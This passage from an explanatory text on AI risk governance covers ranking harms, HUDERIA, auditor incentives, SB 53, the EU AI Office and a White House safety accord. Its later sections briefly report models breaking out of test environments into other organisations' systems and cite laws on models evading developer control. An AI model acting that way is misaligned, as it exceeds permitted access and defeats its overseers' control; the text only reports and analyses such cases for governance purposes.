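Suppose Perlach's managers score scale, scope and irremediability from 1 to 5 and add up the scores. They give unfair rejection 4, 3 and 4, because losing a job opportunity is serious and hard to put right. The leak gets 3, 5 and 4, since it would expose every applicant in the database and nobody can take back a published CV. The outage gets 1 on all three.

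The managers can rank by these totals alone, which is close to the UN approach, or multiply each total by the likelihood:

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Cost to Perlach | Expected loss | Severity (out of 15) | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair rejection | 10% | €200,000 | €20,000 (third) | 11 (second) | 1.1 (second) |
| Support outage | 50% | €150,000 | €75,000 (first) | 3 (third) | 1.5 (first) |
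| Data leak | 5% | €1,000,000 | €50,000 (second) | 12 (first) | 0.6 (third) |

The leak ranks first by severity. When the managers multiply severity by likelihood, the outage ranks first again, even though they are now counting harm to people instead of money. This is because the outage is ten times as likely as the leak, and the leak is only four times as severe on their scale.

Unfair rejection does not rank first in any column, but Perlach still cannot postpone addressing it. EU law forbids disability discrimination in hiring, and the AI Act will also require Perlach to reduce the risk because its ranking software is a high-risk system under the Act. Data protection law similarly requires Perlach to secure applicants' CVs.

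The international norms allow for such duties. The commentary to Guiding Principle 24 recommends starting with the most severe impacts "in the absence of specific legal guidance", and the OECD accepts that domestic legal obligations may inform a company's priorities. But the law does not provide a complete ranking. Perlach has legal duties on both unfair rejection and the leak, and still has to decide how to divide its engineers between them.

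### How HUDERIA works

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, uses almost the same factors as the OECD: scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four elements, which organisations can reorder or use in part:

1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** A team describes the system and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and deployment, maps the possible harms, and makes a first estimate of their severity and probability. Finally it decides how much further assessment the system needs.
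2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies who may be affected, considers which viewpoints its own members lack, and chooses how to consult people.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen, looks for harms it missed, and assesses the four factors again in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides what to do about each harm, who will do it and, where appropriate, how affected people can obtain a remedy.

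The team repeats the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

COBRA ends with a sorting step, which the Council calls triage, so that low-risk systems can skip the rest of the process. The team also asks "zero questions" about whether the system should exist, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better. Perlach's chatbot would probably need no further assessment, because an unanswered question about an invoice hardly affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The outage, which ranked first by expected loss, might therefore never appear in a HUDERIA ranking.

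#### Assessing the harms

In the detailed assessment, the team considers who would suffer most from each harm, because an average score would understate severe harm to a few people. If Perlach's database leaked, most applicants would face embarrassment or unwanted calls, but one might be hiding from a violent former partner, who could then find her address.

Scope covers how many people the effects reach and how long they last. The team also considers exposure, the share of a group that the system harms. Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejected 30 of the 40 disabled people who applied through it in a year. That is far fewer people than the 40,000 whose CVs could leak, but it is three-quarters of the disabled applicants.

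To assess reversibility, the team considers how much effort recovery would take, which may vary between groups. An applicant with several other interviews can recover from a wrongful rejection more easily than one who has spent two years looking for an employer with an accessible office.

In its mitigation plan, the team can follow an order of preference: avoid the harm, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, then compensate them. Perlach could avoid some unfair rejections by removing employment gaps from the ranking. If an update had already caused harm, Perlach could ask employers to reconsider the applicants, and could itself pay compensation where the jobs were no longer available.

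The Council of Europe suggests that organisations consider setting a method for combining the four factors, which could be a numerical calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. The authorities or the project team make the final choice. For human rights, the method may take account of both grave harm to a few people and slighter harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, the Council draws particular attention to widespread and lasting effects.

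#### The scales in the original proposal

An earlier proposal for HUDERIA did contain a formula. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, developed it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Their preliminary analysis used these scales:

| Score | Gravity of the harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
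| 1 | Moderate or minor, with no significant or temporary damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | Unlikely |
| 2 | Serious, with temporary damage | Possible |
| 3 | Critical, with significant and lasting damage | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic, such as death, irreversible injury, loss of liberty or harm to the biosphere | Very likely |

The team scores gravity for the worst case and adds between 0.5 and 2 points for the number of people affected. This gives the severity. It then adds the likelihood:

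risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood

The index runs from 2.5 to 10. In a sample report, discrimination scored 3 for gravity, 1 for people affected and 2 for likelihood. Its total of 6 counted as moderate. A threat to life or personal integrity scored 4 for gravity and the same on the other two measures, and its total of 7 counted as high.

The scales give more weight to severity, which can contribute six points, than to likelihood, which can contribute four. They also give more weight to the gravity of a harm than to the number of people affected. A catastrophic harm to a handful of people has a severity of 4.5, whereas a minor harm to the largest possible group has a severity of 3.

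Leslie and colleagues add the scores because the categories are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity. Suppose each step on a five-point scale multiplies severity or likelihood by ten. A risk scoring 5 and 1 is then ten times as large as one scoring 2 and 3. Adding the scores gives 6 and 5, which is the correct order. Multiplying them, as in the usual matrix, gives 5 and 6, which puts the smaller risk first.

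The proposal used this index only at the start, to decide how much consultation and risk management a project needed. For the later impact assessment, Leslie and colleagues followed UN guidance and proposed ranking harms by severity, with likelihood considered afterwards or not at all. They also left the question of how reversible the harms would be to that stage, when affected people could help to judge it.

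The method that the Council's AI committee adopted in 2024 includes all four factors from the start, uses no numerical scales, and keeps probability in the mitigation plan. This could change Perlach's priorities, because the leak ranks above unfair rejection by severity alone but below it if the managers multiply severity by likelihood.

#### The supporting materials

The committee adopted the first part of the HUDERIA Model, a set of resources for COBRA, in November 2025. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) calls the resources a non-binding tool. It reports that about 90 people from ministries, data protection authorities and other institutions had attended training on the method, and that Ukraine had tried it with AI and blockchain startups. In February 2026 the deputies of the Council's ministers "took note" of the resources, according to the decision in the Council of Europe's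 *HUDERIA Model* (2026).

The resources help a team find risks and judge the four factors. Several examples in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Méthodologie et modèle* (2026) concern recruitment. One is a system that learned from past hiring decisions in science and technology and repeats the discrimination in them. Another, given as an example of medium scale, is an employment agency's filter for about 10,000 applications a year.

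Perlach could use these examples to estimate scope, but the Council of Europe says its materials do not set minimum standards or represent best practice. The Council planned more resources for 2026, including questions to help teams decide whom to consult. The committee also considered another COBRA resource, labelled D, but left it out for now.

### The same factors in a different order

The OECD and the Council of Europe therefore tell organisations which factors to consider but not how to combine them. Suppose Perlach and its rival Aumeister face the same three risks and agree on every estimate in the table. Perlach multiplies severity by likelihood and starts with the outage. Aumeister ranks by severity, uses likelihood only to break ties, and starts with the leak.

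Both companies have considered scale, scope, irremediability and likelihood, so neither has left out a factor. Neither could have reached its ranking by looking only at its own losses. Perlach's engineers still start with the same risk as before, but even Perlach now ranks unfair rejection above the leak, whereas its finance director ranked unfair rejection last.

A fixed formula would make their rankings consistent, but, like the fixed points in Canada's questionnaire, it would give each factor the same weight in every case. The right weight for how hard a harm is to remedy may differ between a wrong invoice and a wrong prison sentence, and Leslie and colleagues point out that human rights have no predetermined order of importance.

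### A credible and disclosed process

Because companies have freedom in how they rank risks, the OECD asks them to show how they reached their priorities. Companies should be able to demonstrate a credible process and progress towards targets that specify outcomes and deadlines. The OECD also recommends consulting stakeholders, including workers and trade unions, and publishing the criteria and reasons for the ranking.

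Perlach might publish its table, explain why it multiplied severity by likelihood, and promise to halve the error rate for disabled applicants by June. A disability organisation could then ask why an invoice chatbot ranked above discrimination. The managers would struggle to answer, so they might change the method. If Perlach published only "we take a risk-based approach", the organisation would have nothing specific to challenge.

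Consultation can change the estimates as well as the formula. Suppose the disability organisation told Perlach that its application form logs out people who use screen readers before they can finish. The managers had estimated a 10% chance of unfair rejection, but it is already happening. With a likelihood of 100%, the expected loss becomes €200,000 and severity multiplied by likelihood becomes 11, so unfair rejection comes first by both methods. The leak still comes first by severity alone, but by only one point, and applicants are losing interviews while the managers debate the ranking.

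Disclosure could be used against the company, however. If Perlach announced in January that it knew of a risk to disabled applicants and would address it in June, a lawyer for somebody rejected in March could quote the announcement. Perlach's managers therefore have a reason to publish less. The OECD's recommendation is voluntary, so it may have the least effect on the companies whose rankings most need outside scrutiny.

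Perlach should also set its formula before anyone enters the scores, as it must with its test thresholds, and record any later change. Outsiders could then at least tell whether the managers had changed the rules to avoid expensive work.

A company does not have to address risks in the exact order it ranks them. If the engineers can stop the application form logging people out in two days, they should do so before starting a six-month project to secure the database. The OECD also asks companies to consider how risks are connected when setting priorities. For example, the same weak password might allow an attacker to shut down the chatbot and steal the CVs, so replacing it would reduce both risks.

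### False precision in the scores

The managers produced the severity score of 12 by choosing three numbers in a meeting, not by measuring the harm. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank harms but don't show how far apart they are. A harm with a gravity of 4 is worse than one with a gravity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying such scores by a probability treats them as exact quantities.

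The number at which a scale starts can decide the ranking. Perlach's managers scored each factor from 1 to 5, so the outage received three points although it hardly harmed anyone. If they had scored from 0 to 4 with the same judgements, the severity totals would have been 8 for unfair rejection, 0 for the outage and 9 for the leak. Multiplying by likelihood would give 0.8, 0 and 0.45, putting unfair rejection first and the outage last.

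Expected losses are also sensitive to small changes in probability. The leak would rank above the outage if its probability were above 7.5% instead of 5%, and a company that has never had a leak can hardly tell those probabilities apart. Scales with verbal labels have the same problem. In the sample report by Leslie and colleagues, discrimination would fall from moderate to low if the team called it "unlikely" instead of "possible". The labels are defined without percentages, so two teams could reasonably disagree about where a 10% chance belongs.

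Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reduce human rights risks to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. Their scores are a provisional guide to how much attention a project needs, and a rough number may be good enough for that. Without any scores, managers might start with the problem that their most important customer complained about. Scores also help people find the source of a disagreement, for example when two managers agree that a leak is "serious" but rate its irremediability 2 and 5.

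The managers should therefore vary their estimates within a plausible range and see whether the order changes. If one risk stays on top, they can be fairly confident about starting there. If two risks keep changing places, as unfair rejection and the leak do here, the managers should treat them as tied and decide on other grounds, such as which one is already harming people.

### Rare catastrophes

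Multiplying severity by probability can put a rare catastrophe near the bottom of the ranking when the severity scale is capped. On Perlach's 15-point scale, the worst possible harm with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000015, so practically any everyday problem ranks above it. An uncapped scale would avoid that, but somebody would have to decide how many times worse a pandemic is than a data leak.

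The additive scales in the HUDERIA proposal have the opposite weakness, because they could let disasters that will almost certainly never happen fill the top of a team's list. A harm scores 1 for likelihood whether it is improbable or highly improbable, so a one-in-twenty chance and a one-in-a-billion chance could receive the same score. A catastrophe affecting the largest number of people would score at least 7 however unlikely it was, while a very likely harm that temporarily damaged a few people's dignity would score 6.5.

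Leslie and colleagues partly avoid the problem by taking some cases out of the scoring. Their questionnaire identifies "prohibitive" risk factors, which call for preventive measures under the precautionary principle when the severity, scale and irremediability of a possible harm outweigh what safeguards can achieve. Such a case keeps its priority however many milder risks there are. The team still has to judge which cases qualify, but it can discuss that judgement openly instead of leaving it implicit in a multiplied score.

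The OECD does not say whether a company should put a rare but very severe risk ahead of a mild but very likely one. It expects the company to show that it is considering and monitoring both, and that it can respond to whichever it finds more significant at the time. A frontier developer could do this by giving catastrophic misuse its own staff and budget, as some do through their frontier safety frameworks, and having another team deal with fraud. The company would then have to weigh the two risks against each other only when it divided its money between the teams.

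### When legal duties come first

Legal duties can also distort a ranking. Suppose Perlach has ten months of engineering and management time, and complying with the AI Act takes eight of them. Suppose also that the people who label CVs for its contractor are falling ill from overwork. The Act's duties for the ranking software do not cover these workers. If Perlach considered severity alone, it might well rank their illness above some of the remaining errors in the software.

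The objection is a good one when the legal work mainly produces documents that protect nobody. It is weaker when the work prevents discrimination, because doing good elsewhere does not excuse a company for treating disabled applicants unfairly. Removing the legal duty might not help the labellers either, because a company that ranked risks by expected loss would probably spend the spare months on the outage.

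Perlach's managers also chose the ten months. They could instead estimate the time they need for legal compliance, rank the remaining risks by severity, and then decide how much time to spend on those. The OECD expects a company's efforts to be proportionate to its size, its involvement in the harm and the severity of the harm. It does not expect the company to solve everything immediately, but it does expect it to move on to lesser impacts once it has dealt with the most significant ones. Perlach could begin to help the labellers by asking the contractor to limit their hours, which would take no engineering time.

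## Checking the choices and enforcing them

Suppose Perlach's managers leave the contractor's labellers out of scope, allow the ranking software to wrongly reject up to 0.5% of qualified applicants, and release an update that wrongly rejects 0.4%. They have recorded every step. Several people could still object, but some of them would check only whether the managers had followed their own procedure.

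| Who checks | Can they reject the choice itself? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perlach's board | Yes, on any grounds | Overrule or replace the managers |
| Certification auditor | Only if the choice breaks a requirement of the standard | Refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Customer | Yes, for the product it buys | Demand changes or buy elsewhere |
| EU market surveillance authority | Yes, for harms the AI Act covers | Order changes, impose fines or take the product off the market |
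| Court | Only by finding that Perlach broke the law | Award damages or order changes |
| OECD national contact point | Yes, by comparing it with the OECD Guidelines | Mediate, recommend changes and publish a statement |

### Boards and customers

The board could immediately bring the labellers into scope, or lower the limit to 0.2%, without having to show that anyone had broken a rule. But directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. They also answer mainly to the company's owners, so they may be just as reluctant to spend money on protecting other people.

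The EU's Code of Practice is meant to get better information to the boards of frontier developers by separating the people who manage a risk from those who check it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. For example, the head of a model team might own the risks, a risk officer support and monitor the team, internal auditors provide the assurance, and a board committee oversee them all. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, because an internal auditor who cannot run tests on a model can check only the paperwork.

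A customer can ask about anything. A large employer could require Perlach to meet a limit of 0.2% and show how its contractor treats the labellers, but a small employer would probably have to accept Perlach's standard terms. Even a large employer has little reason to press Perlach about wrongful rejections, because it rarely learns about the good applicants it never interviewed.

### Certification auditors

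An auditor certifying a company to ISO/IEC 42001 normally reviews its documents first, then checks that staff do what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor returns at least once a year. If the auditor finds a serious gap between the company's practice and the standard, the company must correct it to get or keep the certificate.

At Perlach, the auditor would ask whether the managers had set risk criteria, applied them to the update and recorded who approved the release. If the managers had set a limit of 0.3% and released the update even though it exceeded that limit, the auditor could object. But the auditor could not reject the 0.5% limit as too high, because the standard sets no limit of its own. The standard does require a company to consider its interested parties, so the auditor could also ask why Perlach had left out the labellers, though a reasoned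 answer would usually be enough.

Perlach also chooses and pays the auditor, who could lose the next contract by being strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of such arrangements in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements.

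Auditors under the normal system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. It is still good evidence that an audit can be nearly useless if the company controls the auditor and nobody checks the results.

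AI auditors would find some of these reforms easier to copy than others. A second auditor could repeat Perlach's test on the same 2,000 CVs and compare the error rates. But repeating the test would not show whether 0.5% is acceptable, because that is a judgement about how much harm applicants should have to bear.

### Authorities, courts and complaints

From December 2027, a national market surveillance authority will be able to question Perlach's judgement that the remaining errors in its ranking software are acceptable. It can also reject a provider's claim that its system is exempt from high-risk status, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. Even when a high-risk system meets every requirement, the authority can order the provider to deal with a remaining risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act's duties for the ranking software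 do not cover the labellers' working conditions, so the authority could not require Perlach to include them.

Courts decide whether a company broke the law. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes human resources software, after employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In a similar case against Perlach, the judge would ask whether the software discriminated unlawfully. The managers could use their records to show they took care, but keeping within their own 0.5% limit would not decide the case.

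The labellers' best chance of a hearing is probably a national contact point, an office that promotes the OECD Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. Every government that adheres to the Guidelines must run one. A trade union could complain to the German office that Perlach had ignored illness among its contractor's workers. The office could consider whether Perlach should have included them, because the Guidelines cover harm linked to a company through its business relationships. It could then offer mediation and publish recommendations, but it cannot fine Perlach or order compensation, and Perlach could refuse to take part.

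### Laws that require a plan

To make chicken safe, a regulator could set one cooking temperature for every factory or limit the bacteria allowed in the finished product. It could also require each factory to identify its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) called this last approach management-based regulation. The law requires companies to plan but leaves much of the plan's content to them.

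Coglianese and Lazer expect the approach to suit industries whose companies differ widely and whose results are hard for an authority to measure. If the factories were alike, the authority could simply require the best method. If it could measure bacteria cheaply, it could set a limit and let each factory decide how to meet it. Both difficulties seem to apply to AI. A safeguard for a cancer detector may be useless for hiring software, and nobody can predict how many people a new model will harm.

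The approach also needs companies with some reason to plan well and officials who can recognise a bad plan. A food company loses customers if its food makes them ill, so its interests partly match the public's. Perlach's incentive is weaker because the applicants it harms are not its customers. Officials would need to know a lot about hiring software to notice that a plan had left out people returning from career breaks.

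In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails along a road. They prefer regulation that works like a dog's leash, giving companies room to explore but requiring them to identify and manage their own risks under official supervision. The main objection is that this approach is useless if nobody supervises the companies.

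#### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Environmental regulation offers some encouraging evidence. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied US states that required factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but the effect faded after about six years. Planning may have helped managers find cheap improvements, which eventually ran out.

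In 2012, Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated a Californian rule that requires employers to have an injury prevention programme. They found that inspectors usually penalised employers only for lacking a written programme, and that those penalties had no clear effect on injuries. When inspectors looked further and penalised employers for failures such as not training workers or not investigating accidents, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

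Inspectors did not choose those employers at random, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Still, the contrast is a warning for AI authorities. Checking only whether a developer has published a framework would be much like inspecting an employer by checking only that its paperwork exists.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies this approach to frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act covers largely the same companies from January 2027.

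| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who oversees the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

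California's legislators fixed which disasters a developer's framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
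- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people is far below OpenAI's own 2025 threshold of thousands of deaths. But the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes harms such as depression spread across 50,000 chatbot users.

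A covered developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, tests its models, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report certain dangers.

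#### Keeping one's own promises

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. In the earlier example, two developers set thresholds of 20% and 80% for how often a model succeeds in breaking into a simulated company network. If both released models that succeed half the time, without adding safeguards, California could penalise the first developer for breaking its promise. The second would have kept its promise, although its model is just as dangerous.

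The law therefore makes a strict promise more expensive to break and gives developers a reason to write frameworks that sound cautious but are flexible. The best argument for the law is that state officials might have set the threshold badly, while publication at least lets outsiders compare the two promises. A developer that raised its threshold from 20% to 80% would also have to explain the change publicly. That may be embarrassing, but a developer willing to accept the embarrassment could still go ahead.

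In an early dispute over the wording of such a promise, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

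A company that writes the rules it must follow can benefit from making them vague. A judge can interpret an ambiguous rule but cannot use SB 53 to replace it with a better one. Developers could reduce this problem by giving examples of models that would and would not trigger each safeguard.

New York nearly gave its officials more power over developers' choices. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged a developer that followed its own framework fully, if the framework was weak. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition of amendments, which removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law.

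### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can go further than Californian officials. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so following a weak framework may not be enough. In the example of the two developers, the AI Office could ask the second developer why it waits for an 80% success rate, run its own evaluation of the model and request stronger safeguards.

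*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the powers behind such a request. The AI Office can demand information, interview staff and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market. A breach can cost a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. These powers became enforceable in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the AI Office uses them.

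#### What signing the Code changes

A developer that signs the Code of Practice can use it to show compliance with the Act, and has to report its risk assessments to the AI Office. Soder and Prović think most developers will find the Code the practical choice, because those that show compliance in another way may face greater scrutiny.

A developer that signs the Code can still face enforcement. Signing gives the AI Office specific promises to check, and the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Soder and Prović point out that the Code also indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, so a company that declined to sign, such as Meta, would still be wise to compare its own procedures with it.

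A developer can also sign only part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it had to show compliance in those two areas in other ways.

#### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

The AI Office needs staff who can judge whether a developer's tests are sound. Soder and Prović name this as the Office's first challenge, because officials can make little use of their legal authority if they lack the technical expertise to evaluate a model. For example, an official who does not know how people get around safeguards will struggle to question a report that concludes the safeguards work.

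The number of models covered could make this worse. The Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that the Act's initial threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover about 33 models, though the figures are not directly comparable because one provider may have several models. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and developers keep training larger models, so the Commission may need to use its power to change the threshold.

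Officials also depend on insiders to find risks that a company leaves out of its reports. Earlier drafts of the Code contained provisions for whistleblowers, but the final version only refers to the existing EU directive. According to Soder and Prović, that directive probably does not protect employees outside the EU, including those in the United States, where several leading developers are based. SB 53 gives stronger protection to the employees it covers.

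If developers do submit detailed reports, the AI Office will have more information than it needs for any single case. Soder and Prović hope that the incident logs and risk assessments will become a first record of which assessments predict problems correctly. The AI Office could then compare what happened after releases by the developer with the 20% threshold and the one with the 80% threshold.

### Voluntary frameworks as a legal defence

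Legislators can also give a voluntary framework legal force by offering a defence to companies that follow it. Texas does this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. Among other things, the law forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It can be enforced only by the state's attorney general, who must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation.

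A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through testing or feedback from users, even if it follows no risk management framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework.

Perlach's ranking software doesn't generate text or images, so the managers would probably rely on another recognised framework, either NIST's main framework or ISO/IEC 42001. But they may not need the defence for the career breaks, because in Texas evidence that software has worse effects on one group is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate. The defence would be more useful if an employee had deliberately built in a preference for younger applicants and an internal review had then found it.

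According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required companies using such systems to have a risk management policy that took NIST's framework into account, and gave companies that complied with the framework a defence against enforcement. As first enacted, the law offered this defence only to companies that also discovered and fixed the violation, and it let them follow ISO/IEC 42001 instead of NIST's framework. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law to June 2026 to give themselves time to reconsider it, so companies should check the current text before relying on this defence.

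#### Proving compliance with a voluntary framework

It is hard to say what complying with NIST's framework means, because NIST did not write it as a set of requirements. Its companion Playbook suggests many actions, but NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

Baker McKenzie advises companies to go through the suggested actions anyway. For each action, a company should record whether it is relevant, why, and what the company has done about it, then plan how to close any gaps and repeat the exercise regularly. The firm also warns companies to protect the confidentiality of the legal advice they receive. This is sensible advice for a company that may have to defend itself, but it mainly produces a file of reasons. Perlach could complete such a file with a limit of either 0.5% or 5%, provided it explained why that limit was reasonable.

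A defence based only on the file would protect Perlach without necessarily protecting any applicants. Colorado's original defence also required the company to cure the violation. This gave Perlach a reason to look for unfair rejections before the state did, since finding and correcting them could spare it a penalty. In Texas, a company that follows a recognised framework has a similar reason to carry out internal reviews.

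Such defences can also change without a vote in the state legislature. Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. If NIST deleted a harm from the profile, a company in Texas could rely on the shorter text in its defence, even if state legislators had wanted companies to consider that harm.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far preferred promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

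- **Internal controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned during training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
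- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

Recent incidents had prompted the concern about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the participating companies had already adopted several of the practices, though their safeguards did not always work.

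#### Dates for the promises

The accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment for the boards is weaker. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

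The companies are therefore to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Each company will hire its own, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

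#### Who writes the standards

The companies largely decide the content of their controls themselves. The accord lists subjects that the controls must cover, but does not set the capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

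Joint standards could be better than six separate ones. If the companies agreed on how to test whether a model can attack a network, an auditor could compare their results, and no company would lose business by testing more strictly than its rivals. The companies also know their models better than anyone in government does. But they share an interest in standards that none of them would fail.

The public seems to distrust both companies and regulators. Soder and Prović cite surveys in which 82% of US voters said technology executives cannot regulate themselves, while 63% thought government regulators did not adequately understand new technologies. These results support giving outside experts a role in the standards, but do not show which experts.

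Another federal scheme is even harder for outsiders to assess. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, as Newsday (2026) reported. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Without the text, a biologist cannot tell whether officials are testing for the most dangerous kinds of help a model could give with a virus.

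#### What follows a breach

If a company hires no auditor by 31 December, a court could not enforce the accord against it. The administration could criticise the company publicly, and the company's customers or directors could demand an explanation. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

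A company could still make some of these promises enforceable by repeating them in another document. If a large developer wrote in its Californian framework that an outside auditor would check its controls every year, and then skipped the audit, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53. The developer could avoid that risk by leaving the auditor out, but it would then have to describe its use of outside evaluators in weaker terms, and anyone could compare that description with what its leader had signed at the White House.

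## Revising the scope and reconciling it across jurisdictions

A developer can rewrite one of its own promises if it finds it awkward, but it has to persuade legislators to change a law it dislikes. Supporters of self-set frameworks usually argue that this flexibility allows the frameworks to keep up with AI. Those who prefer frameworks anchored in law and international norms usually argue that these stay consistent, so companies can plan around them and the public knows what to expect.

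A rule can be consistent over time or across companies. In 2026 the EU moved the main deadline in its AI Act only days before it was due, but the change applied to every company at once. OpenAI and Anthropic revised their safety rules separately, and they now promise different things in similar situations.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, counted persuasion among the risks the company tracked. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion from the tracked risks on 15 April.

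OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet the conditions for a tracked risk that it had introduced in the same document, including a high bar for severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

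In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but doubts that it could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone. He also argues that a company should track such risks long before they become problems.

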